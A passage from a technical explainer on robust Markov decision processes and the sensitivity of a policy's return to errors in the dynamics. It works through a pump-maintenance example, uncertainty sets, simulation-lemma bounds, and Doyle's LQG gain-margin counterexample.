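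The lower end of the range, 0.01, is not used in the calculation. Running slow has the higher robust return whenever the upper end exceeds about 0.028, even if the owner thinks such a value is very unlikely.

With the maximum back in the equation, the best action is to run fast in the first seven updates and switches to running slow in the eighth. After $k$ updates, the estimate is the best worst-case return achievable in $k$ steps. If each step is a day, an owner who plans to scrap the pump after a week should therefore run it fast.

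A robust policy is often an ordinary optimal policy for one particular kernel in the set. Grand-Clément proves this for sets that are convex (they contain every mixture of their members) and whose errors are independent between states. For the pump, that kernel is the one with $p = 0.05$. Designing for the worst case then amounts to designing for that kernel, but in a larger system the designer has to solve the whole robust problem to find it.

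### Rectangular sets

In a rectangle, any horizontal position can go with any vertical one. In a circle, a point far to the right can't also be far up. An uncertainty set is rectangular in the same sense if the adversary's choice of probabilities in one state leaves every option open in the others. The literature uses two versions:

- In a state-action rectangular set, the adversary chooses the next-state distribution separately for every pair of state and action.
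- In a state-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for every state, but the distributions for different actions in that state may depend on each other.

The robust Bellman equation above is for the first version. For the second version, the maximum is over the policy's action probabilities in the state, and the minimum is over all the linked distributions jointly.

The recursion takes a separate minimum in each state, so it gives the true worst-case return only if a single kernel in the set attains all those minima. Rectangularity guarantees that such a kernel exists, because it lets the adversary combine the worst distributions for each state. Grand-Clément makes the same point by treating the adversary as a controller. Once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its actions are probability distributions and its reward is the policy's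 loss. Rectangularity lets it choose its action in each state freely, as an ordinary controller can.

The assumption is also close to necessary. Grand-Clément proves that the recursion is correct for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set becomes state-rectangular once all mixtures of its kernels are added. But if the reward depends only on the current state and action, the worst-case return can also be computed exactly for some sets in which a few unknown factors determine the probabilities in every state.

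### What independence costs

Consider a machine that alternates between two sites, A and B. An attempt succeeds with probability $\theta$ at A and $1 - \theta$ at B, and each success earns 1. The unknown $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. It might stand for humidity, which helps at one site and hurts at the other. Starting from A with $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is

$$R(\theta) = \frac{\theta + 0.9\,(1 - \theta)}{1 - 0.9^2}$$

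The lowest value is $0.9/0.19 = 4.74$, at $\theta = 0$, where the machine always fails at A and always succeeds at B. The robust Bellman equation gives a return of 0 instead, because it minimizes over $\theta$ separately at each site. It uses $\theta = 0$ at A and $\theta = 1$ at B, so the machine never succeeds, which is impossible under any single value of $\theta$.

The true worst case can't be lower than the rectangular one, because the rectangular set contains every kernel in the original set. A designer who treats linked errors as independent therefore gets a safe lower bound, but it may be too low to be useful, as 0 is here. The bound would be exact if humidity could change between steps and was always bad for the site in use. Grand-Clément shows that, in general, an adversary that can change the kernel at every step, after seeing the current state, can do as much harm as one choosing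 from the rectangular version of the set. Rectangularity is a reasonable assumption for gusts of wind that differ from moment to moment, but much less so for a robot's mass, which is the same in every state.

The two kinds of rectangular set give different results if the machine can choose its site at each step. Suppose the adversary may pick a new $\theta$ in each state, but the same $\theta$ applies to both sites in that state. This set is state-rectangular. A policy that always chooses A can fail every time, and so can one that always chooses B. A policy that tosses a fair coin succeeds half the time whatever $\theta$ is, so its robust return is $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The best policy for this set therefore has to be random. In a state-action rectangular set, the adversary could make both sites fail at once, and every policy would have a robust return of 0. Ho and colleagues describe state-rectangular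 sets as less conservative and say they typically lead to better policies, for example when the set comes from data.

### When evaluating one policy is intractable

The two-site machine has one unknown, so its true worst case takes one line of algebra. With many linked unknowns, the calculation can be NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it, which nobody has found, would also give a fast method for thousands of other difficult problems. Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from work by Goh and colleagues, that uses one of those problems, the Hamiltonian cycle problem. The task is to decide whether some route through a map of one-way streets visits every junction exactly once and returns to its start.

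A map with $n$ junctions defines a robust Markov decision process with one state per junction. There is only one action, so there is only one policy. A traveller starts at junction 1 and earns a reward of 1 on every visit there, including the first, and 0 elsewhere. The uncertainty set contains every transition kernel that uses only the streets on the map and for which the probabilities of entering each junction sum to 1 over all the junctions that lead to it. This condition on the sums links the transition probabilities of different states, so the set is not rectangular.

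The adversary does most harm by keeping the traveller away from junction 1. The condition on entering probabilities limits how well it can do so, because it implies that the average time between visits is at most $n$ steps. Discounting adds a second limit. The discounted value of the next visit, $\gamma^\tau$ for a gap of $\tau$ steps, is a convex function of $\tau$, so for a given average gap the return is lowest when the gap never varies. Together these facts give

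$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P) \ge \frac{1}{1 - \gamma^n}$$

with equality only if the traveller returns after exactly $n$ steps every time.

If the map has a Hamiltonian cycle, the kernel that follows it reaches this bound. The converse is harder to prove because a kernel that reaches the bound might involve random turns. By Birkhoff's theorem, any kernel in this set is a mixture of kernels without randomness, each of which divides the junctions into one or more separate loops. If junction 1 lay on a loop of fewer than $n$ junctions in any of them, the traveller would sometimes return early. So every kernel in the mixture must follow a single loop through all $n$ junctions, which is a Hamiltonian cycle.

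For four junctions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $1/(1 - 0.6561) = 2.91$. A map with a Hamiltonian cycle has exactly this robust return. A map of two separate pairs of junctions, with each pair joined in both directions, has a robust return of 5.26. A fast way to tell whether any map's robust return is as low as the bound would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

The uncertainty set in this proof is convex and defined by linear equations and inequalities, so the problem is hard even when the set has a simple shape. Grand-Clément also proves hardness for a set in which every state has the same unknown next-state distribution, provided that rewards may depend on the next state. But these results concern the hardest cases of a general problem. If the only unknowns are a robot's torso mass and its friction with the floor, an engineer can still estimate the minimum return with a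 grid of simulations.

### Limiting how often things go wrong

Letting an adversary choose the worst transition probabilities at every step often gives an overly pessimistic estimate of the return. One alternative, the "lightning does not strike twice" model, lets the transition kernel depart from its nominal value at most $k$ times in any run. Because this limit applies to the whole run, the uncertainty set is not rectangular in the original states. The recursion works again if the state also records how many departures have already happened.

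Suppose the fast pump's chance of breaking is normally 0.02 but can rise to 0.05 in at most $k$ steps. Write $V_k$ for the worst-case value of a working pump, always run fast, with $k$ such steps still to come. The adversary does best to use them at once, because later losses count for less and the pump may have broken by then. This gives

$$V_k = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.95 \times V_{k-1}, \qquad V_0 = 8.47$$

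| Bad steps allowed | Worst-case return, always fast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.47 |
| 1 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 8.05 |
| 3 | 7.88 |
| Unlimited | 6.90 |

Running fast has a higher worst-case return than the slow pump's 8.00 if the owner expects at most two bad steps, and a lower one if there may be three. An engineer can more easily judge how many bad steps there may be than whether $p$ could be 0.05 forever.

Budgets are more convincing for evaluating policies than for designing them. The best policy for a budget of three is to run slow until a bad step has used up part of the budget, and then to run fast. But bad steps happen only when the pump runs fast, and if the pump survives one, the controller can't tell that the risk was 5 percent rather than 2. Grand-Clément points out that the model assumes a controller that can observe past probabilities, which few real controllers can do. Evaluating a fixed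 policy such as "always fast" doesn't need this assumption.

In 2016, Mannor and colleagues generalised the budget to $k$-rectangular sets. In such a set, there are at most $k$ different sets of possibilities for the remaining states, whatever has happened so far. An ordinary rectangular set has $k = 1$, and a budget of three departures has $k = 4$. Solving the problem involves enlarging it to at most $k$ times as many states, which is manageable when $k$ is small. The theory covers fixed-length tasks in which no state occurs twice, and its extension to endless tasks is unclear.

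### How large the set should be

Designers usually estimate a kernel from recorded transitions and put around it a set that reflects the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose the owner has records of 1,000 fast steps, taken from many pumps, with 20 breakdowns. The usual approximate 95 percent confidence interval for a proportion is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.02 \pm 0.0087$$

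The robust return of running fast over this interval is 7.95, just below the slow pump's 8.00. With 4,000 steps and 80 breakdowns, the estimate of $p$ is still 0.02, but the interval shrinks to $0.02 \pm 0.0043$ and the robust return rises to 8.20, so the owner should now run the pump fast. The pump itself has not changed, so the robust return partly reflects the designer's uncertainty about $p$.

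If a set built this way has a 95 percent chance of containing the true kernel, then with at least 95 percent probability the policy's true expected return is no lower than the robust return. This guarantee is often cautious, because the robust return can still be a valid lower bound when the true kernel lies outside the set. For example, if $p$ is really 0.005, it lies outside the owner's interval, but the pump's expected return is still higher than the robust return. The guarantee also depends on the future resembling the data, so it doesn't cover wear that began after the records ended.

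The guarantee requires the uncertainty set to contain the true transition probabilities for every state and action at once. With 1,000 state-action pairs and an independent 95 percent interval for each, at least one interval almost certainly misses the true value. Raising the confidence of each interval until the chance of any miss is at most 5 percent makes the intervals about twice as wide. A state-action rectangular adversary then sets every probability to the bad end of its interval, although real estimation errors would go in both directions.

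The best policy can depend on the shape of the uncertainty set as well as its size. The calculations so far assumed that only the fast pump's risk was uncertain. If the owner instead allows every next-state distribution to move by up to 0.03 in total variation distance, the probability of breaking can be as high as 0.05 for a fast pump and 0.03 for a slow one. The robust returns are then 6.90 for fast and $0.8/0.127 = 6.30$ for slow, so running fast is better again.

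A set based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the perturbed distribution as the first argument, reverses the ranking. Outcomes with zero nominal probability then stay impossible, because giving them any probability would make the divergence infinite. With a radius of 0.0163, the fast pump's risk of breaking can rise to 0.05, but the slow pump cannot break and keeps its return of 8.0. The right choice of distance depends on whether the slow pump is really unbreakable or has just never been seen to break, which cannot be determined from either distance.

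### Penalties and risk aversion

The minimum in the robust Bellman equation often has the same effect as a penalty. If next-state distributions can move by up to $\sigma$ in total variation, the adversary shifts probability $\sigma$ from the best next states to the worst one. The expected next value falls by at most $\sigma$ times the difference between the highest and lowest values, and by exactly that much if the best next state has at least probability $\sigma$ to give up. For the fast pump with $\sigma = 0.03$,

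$$V = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.98\,V - 0.9 \times 0.03\,V$$

The last term is the penalty. In machine learning, adding a penalty to an objective to discourage fragile solutions is called regularisation.

Derman and colleagues proved in 2021 that certain state-rectangular problems are equivalent to regularised ones, which can be solved almost as fast as a problem with one known kernel. But Ho and colleagues note that the equivalence holds only for a small uncertainty set, and that the worst-case "probabilities" behind the penalty may be negative or fail to sum to 1. For instance, the calculation could give a broken pump a negative chance of working again, and therefore a negative value, although a broken pump never earns less than 0.

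Worst-case return is also related to risk aversion, even when the dynamics are known exactly. Suppose the owner knows that $p$ is 0.02 but, at every step, counts only the worst 40 percent of possible outcomes, measured by probability. A breakdown has probability 0.02, so it makes up 5 percent of that worst 40 percent. The owner's valuation is therefore $V = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.95\,V$, the same equation as for an adversary with $p = 0.05$, and the result is again 6.90. Grand-Clément shows that a family of risk measures, applied at each step in this way, corresponds to state-action rectangular uncertainty sets.

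Applying the same risk measure once, to the total return of a run, gives 6.35, the average return of the worst 40 percent of new fast pumps. The robust return of 6.90 should therefore not be read as the average of any particular share of bad runs. An uncertainty set can also represent the calculation on total return, but it has to limit the adversary over the whole run, so it isn't rectangular and is much harder to optimise over.

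### Policies that tie in the worst case

Two policies can have the same robust return but different returns under every other kernel in the set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The controller starts in the first state, where it earns nothing, and earns 1 for each step in the second. Action 1 moves it to the second state with probability $\xi$ and action 2 with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.5. From the second state, the controller returns to the first with probability 0.5.

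In the worst case, $\xi$ is 0, so neither action ever works and every policy has a robust return of 0. Robust return therefore doesn't distinguish between the policies, even though action 2 is better for every $\xi$ above 0. For example, at $\xi = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking action 2 returns 4.50, while always taking action 1 returns 2.90.

Abate and colleagues say that one policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every kernel in the set and better under at least one. They call a policy "best-effort" if no other policy strictly dominates it. They propose choosing a best-effort policy from among those with the highest robust return. They prove that such a policy always exists for the state-rectangular sets they study, and they can find one with little more computation than the standard recursion needs.

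There is little reason not to use this rule, but it only breaks exact ties. If the upper end of the range for $p$ is 0.028, the fast pump's robust return is 7.99 and the slow pump's is 8.00. The rule picks the slow pump because it returns 0.01 more in the worst case, although the fast pump returns 8.47 at the nominal $p$ and 9.17 if $p$ is 0.01. Neither policy dominates the other, so the best-effort test does not change the choice. An owner who reports the nominal return next to the robust return would see the tradeoff.

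### Sets too large to tell policies apart

A large uncertainty set can also make very different policies look alike. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the adversary may move every next-state distribution by up to $\sigma$ in total variation. It can always send the system to the least valuable state with probability $\sigma$. If $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest robust values of any state, then $M \le 1 + \gamma\left[(1-\sigma)M + \sigma m\right]$ and $m \ge \gamma m$. Subtracting gives

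$$M - m \le \frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1 - \sigma)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 100 without uncertainty, 9.2 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 2.0 at $\sigma = 0.5$. The limit applies to the values of different states, and it need not make the returns of different policies similar in every system. But if the system has a failure state worth 0 under every policy, such as a broken pump, no policy's robust return can exceed the limit.

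Two hypothetical pumps each earn 1 per step while they work. One breaks with probability 0.001 per step and the other with probability 0.01.

| $\sigma$ | Upper limit | Robust return, breaks 1 time in 1,000 | Robust return, breaks 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 91.0 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 9.17 | 9.09 | 8.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.94 |

The better pump's advantage falls from 81 percent to 8 percent and then to 2 percent, because the adversary breaks both pumps so quickly that their own reliability hardly matters. In effect, a large $\sigma$ lowers the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\sigma)$, so the robust return gives less weight to later rewards. Enlarging the set out of caution can therefore make the measure less sensitive to whether a machine lasts.

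The same flattening helps explain a result about how much data robust methods need. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many simulated transitions an algorithm must sample from the nominal kernel to find a policy whose robust return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For state-action rectangular sets of total variation radius $\sigma$, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number grows as

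$$\frac{S A}{\varepsilon^{2}} \cdot \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{2}\,\max(\sigma,\; 1-\gamma)}$$

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. Without robustness, $1-\gamma$ takes the place of the maximum, so a robust policy never needs more data than an ordinary one, and it needs less once $\sigma$ exceeds roughly $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ the saving is tenfold.

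That tenfold saving assumes a fixed absolute error, and it arises mainly because the robust values span a narrower range, 9 instead of 100. An error of 1 therefore matters far more in the robust problem. To separate policies equally well, the robust estimates must be about eleven times as precise, which by the same formula takes about 120 times as many samples. Even after the tenfold saving, the robust problem needs roughly twelve times as much data as the ordinary one.

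The saving also does not extend to every kind of set. Shi and colleagues studied sets based on chi-squared divergence, which divides the squared change in each probability by the nominal probability. With a radius of about 1, those sets require about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much data as the ordinary problem, or 100 times as much at $\gamma = 0.99$.

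## How sensitive return is to small errors in the dynamics

A worst-case calculation covers a whole set of kernels. An engineer with a single estimated kernel often wants to know only how much a small error in it would reduce the return.

How much a small error in the dynamics reduces return depends on whether anyone updates the controller. Suppose a fast pump's chance of breaking, $p$, rises from 0.02 to 0.05, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the pump keeps running fast, its return falls from 8.47 to 6.90, a loss of 1.58 before rounding. If the owner notices the change and switches to running slow, the return is 8.00 and the loss is only 0.47. The first loss measures the reliability of a fixed policy, while the second measures how much harder the task has become. The difference, 1.10, is the return lost by keeping a policy that is no longer the best one.

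### A derivative for each question

Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019) define a derivative for both cases in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*. They replace the original kernel $P$ with the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$, where $Q$ is any other kernel, such as one in which a previously impossible event always happens, and $\varepsilon$ is the small probability of following $Q$. The derivative is the rate at which return changes as $\varepsilon$ rises from 0.

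For a fixed policy, a recursion much like the Bellman equation gives the derivative. Kern and colleagues treat tasks with a fixed number of steps. With discounting and no final step, the recursion becomes

$$D(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, D(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[Q(s' \mid s) - P(s' \mid s)\right] V(s')$$

where $P(s' \mid s)$ and $Q(s' \mid s)$ already include the policy's choice of action, and $V$ is the policy's value under $P$. The second sum is the immediate effect of the new behaviour, and the first carries forward its effect on later steps.

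For the pump, let $Q$ be a kernel in which a fast pump always breaks at once. Then $D = 0.882D - 0.882 \times 8.47$, so $D = -63.3$. Raising $p$ from 0.02 to 0.05 requires $\varepsilon = 0.03/0.98 = 0.0306$. The predicted loss is $63.3\varepsilon = 1.94$, and the true loss is 1.58.

If the owner re-optimises, the derivative of the best achievable return is the largest fixed-policy derivative among the policies that are optimal under $P$. At $p = 0.02$ only running fast is optimal, so the best achievable return has the same derivative as running fast, $-63.3$. To a first approximation, re-optimising therefore gains nothing. But the best policy switches to running slow at $p = 0.028$, so the prediction is four times too large for an owner who re-optimises. At the switch, both policies are optimal. As more breakdowns are mixed in, the derivative is $-56$ for the fast pump and 0 for the slow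 one, so the derivative of the best achievable return is 0.

### Rare shocks

The method comes from transport planning, where planners often leave unlikely events out of a model because they have no data on them. If the derivative for an event is large, it is worth collecting data on that event. Kern and colleagues prove that the approximation holds uniformly over large families of $Q$, so a planner can rank many possible events by their derivatives.

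Their main example is an investor who divides money between a bond and a risky asset, usually in twelve periods over a year. The asset has an average growth rate of 5 percent and a volatility of 20 percent. In this model the probability that the asset loses half its value in one period is below $10^{-30}$, so a simulation of the nominal market would never produce such a crash. Adding a small chance of such a crash lowered the investor's best expected utility by more than adding the same chance of a 50 percent gain raised it, at every level of risk aversion tested. The period in which the crash could happen made no difference, and whether the investor traded 4, 12 or 52 times a year made almost none.

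The effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of periods in which a crash was possible. This is not evidence that repeated crashes do not compound, because a first derivative adds up the effects of separate events by construction.

Kern and colleagues also found that a very risk-averse investor is hardly sensitive to a crash, but the more cautious investor is the more sensitive one when the effect is measured in wealth instead of utility. They define utility as wealth to the power $\alpha$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means more caution, so utilities for different $\alpha$ are not in the same units. In their comparison, the bond pays so little that every investor puts everything into the asset, and a crash halves everyone's wealth. The crash cuts utility by 16 percent at $\alpha = 0.25$ and by 41 percent at $\alpha = 0.75$. However, a 1 percent chance of a crash is as bad as a sure loss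 of about 0.64 percent of wealth for the cautious investor and about 0.54 percent for the bolder one.

### The exact difference between two kernels

The loss of a fixed policy also has an exact formula. Let $V$ be the policy's value under the nominal kernel $P$ and $\hat V$ its value under the perturbed kernel $\hat P$, and suppose that the expected reward for each action in each state stays the same. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

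$$\hat V - V = \gamma \hat P \hat V - \gamma P V = \gamma \hat P(\hat V - V) + \gamma(\hat P - P)V$$

The unknown difference appears on both sides. Substituting the equation into itself again and again leaves

$$\hat V - V = \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \hat P^t (\hat P - P) V$$

Each term is the error in a single step, weighted by how likely the perturbed system is to be in each state at time $t$. The nominal value function $V$ determines how much the error matters. For the pump, one step of running fast moves a probability of 0.03 from a state with value 8.47 to a state with value 0. After discounting by one step, this reduces the return by $0.9 \times 0.03 \times 8.47 = 0.229$. A worn pump works for a discounted total of 6.90 steps, so the total loss is $0.229 \times 6.90 = 1.58$.

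The derivative uses the same formula with the nominal kernel in place of $\hat P^t$. This raises the number of working steps from 6.90 to 8.47 and the prediction to 1.94. The prediction is too high because a worn pump breaks sooner, so it spends less time at risk than the nominal kernel implies.

A general bound follows if the largest total variation distance between $P$ and $\hat P$, over all states and actions, is $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no value exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a probability of $\varepsilon$ costs at most $\varepsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

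$$\left|\hat V(s) - V(s)\right| \le \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For the pump, the bound is $0.9 \times 0.03 / 0.01 = 2.70$. Researchers call the general result the simulation lemma because it limits the error of a return estimated in an imperfect simulator. In papers that define total variation distance without the factor of $1/2$, the formula has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator.

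### Long horizons

The square in the denominator makes the bound grow quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that errors in the reward matter much less than errors in the kernel, whose effect grows with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

This growth is partly an artefact of the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the standard argument lets the perturbed system lose another $\varepsilon$ of probability at every step, until it has lost more than all of it. They track instead how far the two systems' state distributions still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which never falls below zero. When the two systems have the same rewards, this gives

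$$\left|\hat V(s) - V(s)\right| \le R_{\max}\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}\right]$$

No tighter bound is possible from $\varepsilon$, $\gamma$ and $R_{\max}$ alone, because one system reaches this bound exactly. That system is in effect a pump that never breaks under the nominal dynamics but breaks with probability $\varepsilon$ under the perturbed ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, its return falls by 2.13.

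The next table gives each estimate for the fast pump as $p$ goes from 0.02 to 0.05.

| $\gamma$ | Highest possible return | True loss | Derivative | Lobel and Parr | Simulation lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.58 | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 16.8 | 33.4 | 74.8 | 297 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 28.0 | 68.1 | 968 | 29,970 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the simulation lemma's bound on the loss is three times the highest possible return. The bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $1-\gamma$. Lobel and Parr's bound always stays below the highest possible return, but at $\gamma = 0.999$ it is still 35 times the true loss. This is because it must also hold for a pump that would run forever without the error in the dynamics, whereas this pump breaks after about fifty steps even without the error.

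*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr as evidence that closer analysis can't improve simulation bounds of this kind. For the simulation lemma, that is true only when the kernel error is very small. For larger errors, Lobel and Parr prove a tighter bound.

Lobel and Parr also show that the return of a policy optimised on the wrong kernel falls short of the best policy's return by at most twice their bound. For an owner who designs for $p = 0.02$ when the true value is 0.05, this limits the shortfall to 4.25, and the actual shortfall is 1.10.

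### Where small-error calculations fail

The derivative describes how return changes only near the nominal kernel. Farther away, it can greatly overestimate the loss, as in the last row of the table, where the predicted loss of 68.1 exceeds the pump's entire nominal return of 47.7.

Underestimating the loss is more dangerous than overestimating it. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the Go2 controller that failed at the third grid step had lost only 0.6 points at the first, so extrapolating from the first step would have missed the failure.

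In a system with finitely many states and a discount factor below 1, a fixed policy's return is a smooth function of the transition probabilities. Sudden drops in return occur when a small change in a physical quantity makes those probabilities jump. Suppose a seal holds up to 8 bar, and above that pressure the fast pump's chance of breaking jumps from 0.02 to 0.5. At 6 bar the derivative of return with respect to pressure is 0, even though the return drops to 1.82 above 8 bar.

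Some parameter changes lower the return only in combination. Let $c$ measure how clogged the filter is and $h$ how hot the fluid is, each from 0 (normal) to 1, and suppose $p = 0.02 + 0.3ch$. Neither a clogged filter nor hot fluid changes $p$ on its own. The derivative at the nominal point is 0 in every direction, even when both increase together. But with both at 0.5, $p$ is 0.095 and the fast pump's return falls to 5.39. An engineer who suspects such an interaction has to test large changes in both parameters at once.

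### How large is a perturbation?

A bound based on distance is the same for all perturbations of the same size. Each of the following changes to the pump has a maximum total variation distance of 0.03 from the nominal kernel.

| Change | Effect on "always fast" |
|---|---|
| A fast pump breaks with probability 0.05 instead of 0.02 | −1.58 |
| A slow pump breaks with probability 0.03 instead of never | 0 |
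| A broken pump starts working again with probability 0.03 | +0.28 |

The pump's new weakness at slow speed doesn't change the return of a policy that never runs it slowly. The identity reflects this because it counts errors only in the states and actions the policy uses, whereas the simulation lemma's bound depends on the largest error in any state and action.

Kern and colleagues give an example of two changes that are the same size but have opposite effects. A shop can hold four units of stock and faces demand for one, two or three units in each of three periods, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its best expected profit, starting with no stock, is 16.53. The derivative of this profit is −34.1 for a new chance of no demand and +16.0 for a new chance of demand for four units. A 1 percent chance of no demand in every period would thus lower profit by about 0.34, while the same chance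 of demand for four units would raise it by about 0.16. The two new demand distributions are equally far from the old one under both total variation and Wasserstein distance. Kern and colleagues conclude that the shop should check more carefully whether demand can ever be zero.

The distance between two transition kernels doesn't show whether moving from one to the other helps or harms. Müller (1997), in *How does the solution of a Markov decision process depend on the transition probabilities?*, proves that if a change in the kernel shifts outcomes towards better states, in a sense that fits the shape of the value function, the best achievable return can't fall. A policy that is optimal for the worse kernel also earns at least its calculated return under the better one. An engineer who can find a kernel known to be pessimistic in this sense can therefore design a policy for it and treat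 the calculated return as a lower bound on the true return.

For changes without a clear direction, Müller proves that the best achievable return changes continuously with the kernel. His bound builds up the error one step at a time. Each step adds at most the distance between the kernels times a measure of how strongly values vary between states, and that measure has to match the distance:

$$\left|\sum_{s'} \left[\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right] V(s')\right| \le \begin{cases} \text{total variation} \times (\max V - \min V) \\ \text{Wasserstein} \times \text{steepest slope of } V \end{cases}$$

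The steepest slope is the largest difference in value per unit of distance between two states. Müller argues that Wasserstein distance, which he calls the Kantorovich metric, often suits applications better than total variation.

In Müller's inventory model, suppose a planner believes that demand is always 10.0 units when it is really always 10.1. The total variation distance between the two demand distributions is 1, its maximum, so a bound based on it is useless, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.1. If storing a unit or delivering it late costs at most 1 per period and $\gamma = 0.9$, Müller's recursion shows that the best expected costs over three periods under the two demands differ by at most $5.23 \times 0.1 = 0.52$.

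In *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, Csáji and Monostori (2008) prove that, for discounted processes, the best achievable return changes by at most a constant times the change in the transition probabilities. This bound holds even where the optimal policy switches abruptly.

Other researchers measure the distance between whole decision processes, including their rewards. In *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2022) call a group of controllers resilient if it keeps a set fraction of its original performance in every changed process within a set distance of the original. Their simplest distance is the number of elementary changes between the two processes, each of which alters one reward, the starting state, or the outcome of one action in one state. They warn that this count can be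 small for very different processes. Raising the fast pump's chance of breaking from 0.02 to 1, for example, is a single change. The count can also be large for similar processes, since making a robot 1 percent heavier alters the outcome of nearly every action in every state.

For their experiments they use a distance from earlier work by Song and colleagues. It compares each state $s$ in the original process with a state $s'$ in the changed one:

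$$d(s,s') = \max_a \left\{\left|r(s,a) - r'(s',a)\right| + c\, W_d\!\left(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P'(\cdot \mid s',a)\right)\right\}$$

Here $r'$ and $P'$ are the rewards and the kernel of the changed process, $c$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $W_d$ is a Wasserstein distance that uses $d$ as the distance between states. Two states are therefore far apart if they lead to very different rewards later.

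With $c = 0.9$, the distance between a working new pump and a working worn one ($p = 0.05$) is 1.58, exactly the return that the fast pump loses. This match is of limited use because computing the distance takes about as much work as computing the loss directly. The distance also does not depend on which policy is running, because it takes a maximum over actions. If only the slow pump becomes less reliable, breaking with probability 0.03, the distance is 1.80, although a pump that always runs fast loses no return.

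### An optimal controller with almost no margin

The bounds above assume limited rewards and either discounting or a fixed number of steps. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, a standard problem in control engineering, shows what can happen without these conditions. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the command, plus random pushes called process noise. The controller receives only a noisy measurement of part of the state. Its reward at each step is minus a penalty that grows with the square of the state and of the command. The optimal controller, which engineers can calculate exactly, estimates the state from past measurements and applies a command proportional to the estimate.

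Engineers describe such a controller's tolerance for model error by its gain margin, the range of factors by which the system's response to commands can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. Outside this range, deviations and the average cost grow without limit. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that optimal controllers of this kind have no guaranteed gain margin.

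Doyle's counterexample has two state variables and one command. Let $q$ be the penalty on the state and $\sigma$ the strength of the process noise, with the command penalty and the sensor noise both fixed at 1. The loop is unstable whenever the real response exceeds the modelled one by a factor of more than

$$1 + \frac{1}{\left(2 + \sqrt{4+q}\right)\left(2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}\right)}$$

The first bracket measures how strongly the controller acts on its estimate, and the second how strongly the estimate reacts to each new measurement. At $q = \sigma = 1$ the system can respond 5.6 percent more strongly than modelled before reaching this limit. At $q = \sigma = 1{,}000$ the margin is 0.09 percent, and raising $q$ or $\sigma$ further can make it arbitrarily small.

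In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested whether a learned controller has the same weakness. They used Doyle's system with $q = \sigma = 1{,}000$ and time steps of 0.1 seconds. The learning method tuned four parameters by gradient ascent, taking 100 steps from each of 30,000 random starting points, and kept the best result.

| Controller | Average cost | Stable range of response, relative to the model |
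|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 |
| Learned | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |

An actuator 0.1 percent stronger than modelled would destabilise the optimal controller. The learned controller's cost was about 8 percent higher and its margin was wider, but it would also fail with an actuator 2 percent stronger than modelled. Venkataraman and Seiler computed the expected rewards and their gradients exactly instead of estimating them from trial runs, so a shortage of training data can't explain the small margin. The simulation lemma gives no finite bound here, because the cost of a step has no upper limit and $R_{\max}$ would have to be infinite. A short trial might not reveal the instability either, since the deviations grow slowly just outside the stable range.

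Training with more process noise makes the margin smaller in this example, as Doyle's formula implies, even though a controller used to disturbances might be expected to cope better with other errors. Process noise does not depend on what the controller does, whereas an error in the system's response to commands grows with the commands, and its effects return to the controller through the sensors. With stronger process noise, the best state estimate reacts more sharply to each measurement, so the feedback loop amplifies such an error more.

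Venkataraman and Seiler had more success when they multiplied the commands in training by a random factor between $1-b$ and $1+b$. This is domain randomization applied to the right quantity, the strength of the actuator. They tried values of $b$ from 0 to 0.4, with twenty training runs each. Larger values gave wider margins but higher costs, so an engineer can adjust $b$ to balance the two.

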